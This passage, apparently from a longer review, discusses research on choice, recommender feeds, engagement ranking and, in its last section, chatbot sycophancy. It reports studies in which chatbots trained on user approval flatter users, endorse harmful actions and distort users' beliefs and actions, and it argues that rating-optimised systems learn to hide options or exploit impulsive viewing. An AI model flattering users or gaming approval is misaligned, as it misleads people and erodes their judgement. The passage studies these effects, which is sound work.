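Students in the first experiment knew whether the choice was final before they made it, so those with a final choice may simply have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home. After choosing, they learned whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. When students ranked the posters again fifteen minutes later, the 14 with a final choice had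 moved their own poster up by an average of 0.7 places, while the 15 who could exchange theirs had hardly moved it. The remaining students, who again only made predictions, expected no such difference.

The researchers also described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather join. About 66% wanted the version with exchanges, and 84% thought the average student would want it too. The lower satisfaction with exchanges was found in a different group, and these students were answering a hypothetical question about posters, not their own photographs. The samples were also small and came from one university. Still, the two experiments had consistent results, and the second removes the most serious objection to the first.

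Suppose an online shop lets an automated system choose its returns policy and rewards the system according to how much customers like their purchases two weeks later. If shoppers behave like these students, the system will learn to make every sale final. Two thirds of the customers would have opposed that, but few would complain, because they wouldn't know they had lost anything or that the loss had made them happier. In the terms used for Martin's evenings, losing the right to exchange makes the circumstances term slightly negative, and the extra liking makes the person term positive.

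Gilbert and Ebert wouldn't necessarily agree with the voters. They think that wanting to keep one's options open is sometimes foolish, since it can leave people less satisfied in a way they don't foresee. This is a fair objection to treating the earlier person's judgement as final, because here that judgement rests on a wrong prediction. But they also accept that a right to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about what they are choosing and could make a terrible mistake, as with a job or a marriage. They add that people may enjoy having the right for its own sake.

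An average rating can easily hide terrible mistakes. In the photography experiment, only one student asked to swap her print, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the comparison therefore includes nobody who used the right to swap.

In the poster experiment, the experimenter had no spare copies of the posters to hand over, and told students so at the end. During the experiment, the two groups differed only in what the experimenter had told them. A system might therefore get the same effect without removing any option, by telling people that it is too late to change their minds.

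### Does too much choice make people unhappy?

Most of the research varies how many options people have, not whether they can reverse a choice. The best-known experiments are in *When Choice Is Demotivating*, by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000). They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams and gave everyone who stopped a discount coupon. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who picked a chocolate from 30 kinds rated it 5.5 out of 7 on average, while those who picked from 6 kinds rated theirs 6.3. As payment for taking part, 48% of the people with the small selection chose a box of chocolates over money, compared with 12% of those with the large one.

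This effect, usually called "choice overload", has proved hard to reproduce. Scheibehenne, who co-wrote the 2010 review, repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. An attempt to repeat the chocolate study also failed.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then pooled 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They measured the harm done by a larger assortment in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning overload and negative numbers meaning that people did better with more options. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. For seven experiments that reported only that the effect was negligible, the researchers entered a zero, which pulls the average slightly toward zero. Overload was greater in published studies than in unpublished ones, and it was smaller in later studies than in earlier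 ones. This pattern is common after a striking early result attracts attention.

An average near zero could mean that the number of options hardly ever matters, or that having more options helps some people and harms others. The individual results varied more than chance would explain. Much of that variation disappeared when the researchers set aside the six highest and six lowest results, so a few experiments with large effects in both directions may account for most of it. But, as one might expect, people who already knew what they liked, or knew the product well, did better with more options.

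Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) studied the variation in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. They analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, and they mainly want to get the decision over with. After accounting for these conditions, they found a significant overall effect of assortment size, contrary to the earlier finding.

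The two results can be reconciled, because an average over whichever experiments people happened to run can be zero even if overload reliably appears under certain conditions. But researchers who look for those conditions after seeing the results may find patterns that won't hold up in new experiments. It is also unsettled whether the choice of measure matters. Chernev and colleagues, including Böckenholt, found that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and wanting to switch could be used interchangeably as measures of overload. In *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, McShane and Böckenholt (2017) used a more detailed statistical model and found that overload varied substantially with the measure.

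In *Let Me Think About It* (2025), Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri gave more than 2,200 people £2.50 each to divide between themselves and real British charities. With more charities to choose from, people donated about 4 pence more and were more satisfied with their decision, but they also found the choice harder, thought about it more, and felt more regret. Regret and satisfaction can therefore rise together, which the calculation about Martin's films doesn't allow for. A system would have offered these donors the longer list if it maximized satisfaction and the shorter one if it minimized regret.

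Yeganloo and colleagues also describe an Indonesian donation site where the results went the other way. Donors chose among individual people in need, each with photographs and a detailed story. They gave most when they saw three people, less when they saw eight, and even less when they saw ten. Considering ten people's troubles is probably harder for a donor than reading a list of charity names.

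All this suggests that a system that learns from ratings will get higher ratings from some people by shortening the list, but not from others. If Chernev and colleagues are right, the gain is largest with people who are tired, in a hurry or unsure of their tastes. People unsure of their tastes may also have the most to learn from trying unfamiliar things, and a satisfaction score taken right after the choice won't measure that learning.

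### Options that nobody removed

Recommender systems rarely remove anything. If a music service deletes a podcast, its listeners have lost an option. If the service merely leaves the podcast off the first screen, anyone who knows its name can still search for it. Their options are the same, and what has narrowed is their attention. (Locked doors in care homes, which a later section covers, are a much plainer case of removal.)

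In practice, not recommending an option can be almost the same as removing it. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) cites a 2016 finding that recommendations accounted for 80% of the hours people streamed on Netflix. A film that is never recommended is still available, but few people will probably find it.

People react differently to having options taken away than to having them hidden. Gilbert and Ebert note that people tend to respond with anger and regret when something threatens their freedom to decide. But people don't get angry about a podcast they have never heard of, or compare it with the one they are playing. A system that benefits from people having fewer options will therefore often do better by hiding some than by removing them.

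The clearest evidence of how recommendations affect the variety of people's choices comes from a randomized experiment on Spotify. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) compares users who got podcast recommendations based on the music they played with users who got the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast streams by about 29% and reduced the diversity of what each listener streamed by about 12%. Diversity across all listeners rose by about 6%, because different people's choices had less in common.

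That experiment supports a claim about cause and effect, which is rare in this field. But both groups got recommendations, one personal and the other based on popularity, so we can't infer what people would have chosen without any. A narrower range also isn't necessarily a loss. A listener who tries a comedy show, a true-crime series and a business podcast because they are popular, and likes none of them, has a more varied history than someone who has found two gardening programmes and loves both.

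*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that people who listened to a wide range of music were more likely to stay with the service and to become paying subscribers. Recommended listening was less varied than what people chose for themselves, and people whose listening became more varied over time did so by relying less on recommendations. This part of the study is observational. People who love music may both explore more and keep their subscriptions, in which case pushing someone toward variety wouldn't make them stay.

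If variety does make people stay, though, a platform has a commercial reason to keep their tastes broad. A system that optimises for tonight's listening would favour a familiar song that someone is sure to play, while one that optimises for the next year might introduce some jazz. Russell predicts the opposite, that looking further ahead gives a system more reason to make people predictable. Both effects could occur on the same platform, and Spotify's data don't show which would be larger.

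### Narrowing by mistake

Some narrowing happens because a system misreads what people like. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. People tend to choose from what they see, so a choice reflects the recommendations as well as the person's taste. A system trained on those choices treats them as evidence of taste alone. It recommends the same items to similar people, and their choices add more misleading evidence. In the simulations, people's choices became more alike than their tastes justified, and people got less value from what they chose than they could have.

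The simulated users became more alike, but Spotify's listeners became less alike. The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one that knew everybody's tastes, while Spotify compared its personal recommendations with lists of popular podcasts, which direct everyone to the same programmes.

Haupt shows that even a system that only wants the best for its users can narrow what they get. The model has two kinds of people, a majority and a minority that makes up a share α of the population. Each kind likes one item and gets nothing from the other. The system can't observe taste directly and sees only a noisy reading, centred on 0 for minority users and on 1 for majority users, with standard deviation κ. To satisfy as many people as possible, it should recommend the minority item whenever the reading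 falls below

x* = ½ + κ² ln(α/(1 − α))

The model describes a population, but the same arithmetic applies to one person's moods. Suppose Martin wants opera on one evening in ten and crime drama on the other nine, so that α = 0.1. With quite accurate readings (κ = 0.25), the system offers him opera on 9.8% of evenings, almost as often as he wants it. As the readings become less accurate, that falls to 6.2% at κ = 0.5 and 0.8% at κ = 1, or about three evenings a year. This happens because crime drama is the safer guess when a reading is unclear, so the system is right to offer it each time.

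Haupt proves that the rarer taste never gets more than its share when the noise is symmetric, meaning roughly that the system misreads both tastes in the same way. With other kinds of noise, the rarer taste can get anything from nothing to twice its share. Suppose the system gets one particular reading on all of Martin's opera evenings and on one in nine of his crime evenings. That reading comes up on 20% of evenings, and he wants opera on half of those. The system loses nothing by offering opera on all of them, so he gets twice as much opera as he would have chosen. Imperfect recommendations can therefore widen what someone sees, but only with a special kind of error.

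The sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied revealed a feed that had been too narrow. Users who seldom saw celebrity videos had few chances to show that they liked them. Platforms don't retrain their systems for every weak signal, so this kind of mistake can last until something like the campaign interrupts it.

Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately use similar campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed. In one respect, recommendation widened what these users saw, though a feed that adds celebrities has to leave something else out. The users also stayed up later, when some of them might have preferred to be asleep. The next section discusses the question this raises about self-control.

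### Filtering as a service

Most people want someone to filter their options for them. Britain has more than 170,000 registered charities, about 4,500 of them concerned with animals, and a donor with £20 for a dog shelter doesn't want to read about all of them. A good filter saves time and can turn up things a person would never have found alone. Without a recommendation, people usually turn to the bestseller list, though researchers who worry about hidden options sometimes write as if people would search the whole catalogue.

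This reply seems right to me for most everyday filtering, and the evidence on diversity doesn't refute it.

The case for filtering a person's options is weaker when the person doesn't know that a filter is on or can't widen it. It is weaker still when a system filters because shorter lists get better ratings, since those ratings may come from people who never learned what they missed.

Letting people pick more than one option can also relieve overload, without shortening the list. When Yeganloo and colleagues let donors split their money among several charities, donations rose by about 23 pence, with no more regret and no less satisfaction. Donors avoided the decision more when they had many charities but could pick only one, so a long list may be hard partly because people have to reject nearly everything on it. A film service could do the same by letting Martin save five films for later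 instead of hiding fifteen.

A designer could also keep the filter and add a button that shows everything. The few people who need the hidden options could then see them, much as the one student who wanted her other photograph could swap. But if Gilbert and Ebert's result applies to filters, which these studies didn't test, the button might make everyone else slightly less satisfied with their choices, even if they never pressed it. A system that maximizes satisfaction alone would then learn to leave the button out.

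## Feeds, attention and what users say they want

Someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. may be enjoying it, or may have meant to go to bed at midnight. The platform's records look the same either way, and the software that picks tomorrow's videos learns from those records.

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that a platform's broad aim of keeping people entertained is too vague to determine which post a particular person should see next. Platforms therefore predict specific reactions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. If Martin stares at a post about a parking dispute for two minutes,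 his pause becomes a training example, and similar posts rank higher for him and for people like him.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a simplified version of how a feed combines these predictions:

score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − penalties

The penalties apply to likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Suppose Martin has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it. For the parking post, the chances are 5%, 15% and 5%. If he would spend the same time looking at each, the photo gets 0.46 from the first three terms and the parking post gets 1.00, so the parking post ranks higher even though he is six times as likely to like the photo.

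Other design features affect whether he stops to ask himself if he wants another post. Autoplay starts the next video unless he stops it. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where he would otherwise have to decide whether to go on. The rewards are unpredictable, as with a slot machine, because most posts are dull, a few are delightful, and he can't tell which kind comes next. Notifications bring him back after he has left. These features don't remove any options, since he can close the app whenever he likes, but they leave fewer moments when he is likely to consider it.

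*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) points out that companies continuously refine these features through A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Such a test can show that people watch more with autoplay on, but minutes watched don't show whether people are glad they watched more.

### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants its users to be happy but can only see how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because the guests keep emptying it. The guests may love the chips, or they may hope someone will take the bowl away.

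In their model, a user sees one item after another, and two mental processes share control. The impulsive process responds only to the current item. If the item appeals to the user on impulse, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user decides reflectively, taking the rest of the session into account. The decision to open the app is also reflective.

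Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective process, and W the value of whatever the user could have done with the same time. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective process still wants more. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive process is m, which the researchers call "moreishness" (and write as p). Then

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

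expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. It lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W more than the alternative. After that, the user has had enough but stays as long as each item engages the impulsive process. This adds m/(1 − m) items on average, each wasting time worth W. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

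Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8 for Martin's evening videos, and the platform steadily makes them more moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (m) | Videos per session | Martin's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit to Martin falls to zero. If the platform pushes any further, its most engaged user abruptly quits, which would baffle anyone who took long sessions as a sign of enjoyment.

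But Martin can also gain a lot from a session of ten videos. If m is 0 and q rises to 0.9, he again watches ten videos on average, and his utility is 10. Session length alone can't distinguish this case from the one in which he gains nothing.

Moreish content isn't always bad, either. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v = 2 + m in Martin's case, his utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as m increases from 0 to 0.55, then falls. A platform that maximizes session length would raise m to about 0.90, where he watches 14 or 15 videos and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to his utility only up to a point, and the platform can't tell where that point is.

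The researchers prove that, in this model, the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that maximizes the user's utility for only two reasons. Either the more engaging content is more moreish, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

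In this model, nobody's tastes change, but the impulsive process makes more of Martin's decisions. Unlike real people, he also knows in advance how a visit will go on average. The claim that his utility falls depends on treating the reflective process's preferences as his actual ones, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues state openly.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together. Comparing two feeds for the same person accounts for some people following angrier accounts than others.

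| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
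| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked. They disliked its choice of political tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political content, the result fits Kleinberg's model, but it doesn't support the idea that people generally dislike their feeds.

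The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and it made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers weren't shown more tweets from their own side.

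That third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had chosen, so it may have had few civil posts from opponents to choose from. The audit also covers only a single moment. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changes to the ranking had no significant effect on people's political hostility over up to three months.

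A later audit of the same platform, by then called X, found a similar mismatch (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The researchers asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

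Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but tentative, since the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people and the researchers didn't test the mechanism experimentally.

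### Are people's answers more reliable than their behaviour?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may say whatever they think the researcher wants to hear. It costs nothing to tell a researcher that you would like more documentaries. Brown adds that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them, in which case a survey partly creates the thing it measures. (Brown also argues that feeds frustrate people's desires about which desires to have, a standard that a later section examines.)

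The third Twitter feed shows another difficulty. Following people's considered answers would have meant showing them less of the other side's politics, which would also have narrowed their attention. Some may have had good reasons for wanting that, but anyone who values exposure to opposing views can't assume that reflection will lead people to seek it.

The X audit suggests that contrasting what people say with what they do is too crude, since likes and reposts are behaviour and both fitted what people said about their values. A platform might learn a good deal about what people value just by giving less weight to replies and pauses. Behaviour can also reveal a considered preference directly, as when somebody pays for a tool that locks them out of Instagram.

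### People who limit their own use

In 2020, for *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song had about 2,000 American adults install an app that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and 78% kept binding limits through the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting feature for three more weeks.

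Most of the students in Gilbert and Ebert's study wanted to keep the right to exchange a poster, but these phone users gave up money to lose an option for part of each day. A system that treated every loss of options as harm would refuse to help the phone users.

A separate random group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Using the apps less seems to have made people want them less, and heavier use presumably makes people want them more.

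The economists combined the two results in a model of habit and temptation. It implies that people would use these apps an average of 48 minutes a day less, or 31%, if they had no problems with self-control. This is more than the 22 minutes because each day's overuse strengthens the habit and raises use on later days. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

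The effects on wellbeing were much smaller. During the paid reduction, an overall index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. The index improved even less with the limits, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States. They also cite estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay. So a person can watch too many videos and still be much better off with the app than without it.

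The participants were volunteers recruited through online advertisements, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideals. Fewer people would probably set limits if a phone only offered the feature in a menu. The experiment also took place before short videos became as popular as they are now, and it included nobody under 18.

### What happens when people leave

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of quitting, conducted before the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. They then asked all participants how often they had felt happy, depressed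 or anxious in the past month.

Six weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. As the magazine Reason (2025) stressed, the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in a large meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

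This is good evidence against the claim that Facebook or Instagram makes the average adult miserable. It is weaker evidence about life with less screen time, because people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compares one app with others. It also covers only people who were willing to leave for $25 a week, and some of them may have been affected more than the average suggests. In exploratory analyses, the benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women aged 18 to 24.

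*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual method of valuing a platform is misleading. That method measures how much someone would need to be paid to give up TikTok while everybody else keeps it, and much of that amount may reflect the fear of missing out. In experiments with real incentives, the researchers also asked college students how much they valued having everyone leave together.

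According to a summary of an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students needed to be paid $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures mean that using it along with everyone else is $28 worse than a world without it, and being the only one off it is another $59 worse. Staying is the sensible choice for each student, although many would prefer the app not to exist. The published version also concludes that the platforms' value to these students becomes negative once the effect on people who stay off is included.

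Better self-control wouldn't help with this kind of trap. The students may be using TikTok as much as they would choose to on reflection, given that their friends are on it. They want a social life in which nobody needs the app, but none of them can choose that alone, and no record of their use will show that they want it. The result comes from college students, however, and may not apply to Martin, who watches film clips by himself.

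### Changing what the feed optimizes

Many platforms already ask some users whether they want to see posts like a particular one, train a model to predict the answers, and include the predictions in the ranking. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven major platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms do this and that it can make users more likely to keep coming back. Survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so engagement still has the most influence on the ranking.

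Questions about single posts also fail to measure how much people want to watch in total. Martin might want each of forty videos and still not want to watch all forty. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people about whole sessions and checking how satisfaction varies with length. If it rises at first and falls in long sessions, the content is probably good but too hard to stop watching. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. But if its only goal were to minimize unwanted time, it would count a user who never opened the app as a perfect result.

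In their model, putting breaks in a feed can also help the user. In the version where Martin watches ten videos and gains nothing, suppose one video in ten is replaced with a reminder that has no value and never hooks or satisfies him. His sessions shrink to about 8.6 items, and his utility rises from 0 to about 1.4. If the videos weren't moreish, the same reminders would only be a nuisance.

People abandon a time limit that is too strict, but can ignore one they can cancel with a tap, as the built-in tools on most phones allow. In the limit experiment, Allcott and colleagues let some participants override their limits only after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, people deciding whether to use an app twenty minutes from now will choose more as they would have in advance, and they can still use it when they need to.

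Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people tell a recommender in plain words what they want, for example never to see war films. The system adds a term to the usual score:

new score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

A language model could judge the fit, but asking it about millions of items for every request would be far too slow. The researchers therefore had one make 220,000 judgements in advance and trained a faster model to imitate them. In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, people felt more in control and were more satisfied with their recommendations, and their engagement didn't fall.

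Results from nineteen film enthusiasts can't show how this would work on a social feed late at night. Much also depends on w, which platforms would usually set through A/B tests. If a company judged those tests by minutes watched, the text box could end up having very little effect. People rarely use existing controls such as "see less often" buttons, and the buttons often don't work well. Still, a written request has an advantage over a click, because the person writes it while thinking about what they want and can change it later.

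### Courts and regulators

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, was the first about social media addiction to reach trial, with thousands more pending. In their brief that June, Allcott and colleagues described the law as unsettled and cited a preliminary European Commission finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

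Legislators have mostly focused on children. Australia passed a law in 2024 that bars under-16s from major platforms. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from the same year, prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an algorithmically selected feed without a parent's consent. A 2019 US Senate bill would have gone further by banning endless scroll and autoplay and limiting everyone to 30 minutes of social media a day unless they chose otherwise.

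All these measures need a way to distinguish addictive features from ones people simply enjoy, since both increase time spent. Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether users would choose the feature in advance. Someone who watches alone at midnight might not choose autoplay, while someone cooking with wet hands might. Twitter's engagement ranking would give a mixed result even for one person, because the adults in the audit slightly preferred its tweets overall but would rather have had different political ones.

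## Chatbot approval ratings and users' judgement

If training rewards a chatbot for pleasing people, it can write agreement tailored to each user, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant.

### How a chatbot learns from approval

A chatbot starts as a large language model, trained on an enormous collection of writing to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward in that last stage combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

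People can't rate every answer that training produces, so developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people prefer. They use its predictions as the reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also use training material generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

Suppose Martin shouts at a friend for cancelling a visit, then asks a chatbot whether he was in the wrong. A useful answer may depend on why the friend cancelled, which Martin might not know. The chatbot can tell him he had every right to be upset based only on his own account, and Martin will rate the reply himself. If the chatbot got his gas bill wrong, he would eventually find out, but nothing similar will correct a flattering answer about the quarrel.

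A chatbot can contradict what a user says and still approve of the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who admits to having done something wrong and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 approved of what users had done. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had decided that the poster behaved badly in all 2,000 cases.

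Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of the requests for advice. The models' average rate was 48% higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points. The models sided with the person in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions. One Reddit user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. Forum users replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

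For the advice and the harmful actions, these rates cover only replies that clearly took a side. Fewer than a third of a typical model's replies did, since many just answered the question. When the researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies to the advice requests, two of the smaller models endorsed people less often than humans did, but the rest still endorsed them more often.

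The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such replies affect people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported two of them, with 1,604 people, in a preprint of the same name. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

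Afterwards, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, after agreement rather than criticism | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
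| Imagined quarrel, with advice labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Neither a warm tone nor a label identifying the advice as AI-written significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it.

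A possible explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of the live chats, in which the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of the participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

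This is some of the most direct evidence that a system people rate highly can narrow their deliberation. However, the researchers measured what the chatbot wrote, not what people thought about, and didn't test whether leaving out the other side caused the drop in willingness to make amends. A chatbot told to condemn someone's behaviour also has an obvious reason to mention the person that behaviour hurt.

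The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from agreement making them overconfident. Cheng and colleagues say they found neutral replies hard to include because readers often took them as approval. The missing comparison matters most in the live chats. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous quarrels for these and nobody established who was right, so some people who felt more justified may have been correct.

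However, the agreeable version was much closer to real products than the critical one. When the researchers had GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 continue the same conversations, both endorsed the users about as often as the agreeable version did.

### Approval in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. The conversations took place over one week in December 2025. An automated system classified them without showing researchers the users' messages, and looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's judgement:

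| Type of distortion | What could happen to the user | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Comes to hold false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement | Adopts the chatbot's view of what is right or important in place of their own | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | Does something that doesn't fit their own values | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common subject.

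Where there was a risk of false beliefs, the most common cause was the chatbot affirming what the user already thought. The chatbot rarely made things up. The beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or intending, as when a user asks whether a partner is being manipulative. The chatbot has heard only one side of the story, as in the quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied.

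Sharma and colleagues compare "potential" to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor never misuses it. They searched separately for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

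Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me". Most people who regret a message probably don't tell the chatbot, so the researchers regard their figures as likely lower bounds. The classifier could also have mistaken a justified belief for a false one, since it usually had only the user's account. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level on a four-level scale, a fairly loose standard that counts a moderate case rated severe as a match.

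To find out whether people liked these conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| Type of distortion | Rating when there was moderate or severe potential | Rating when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
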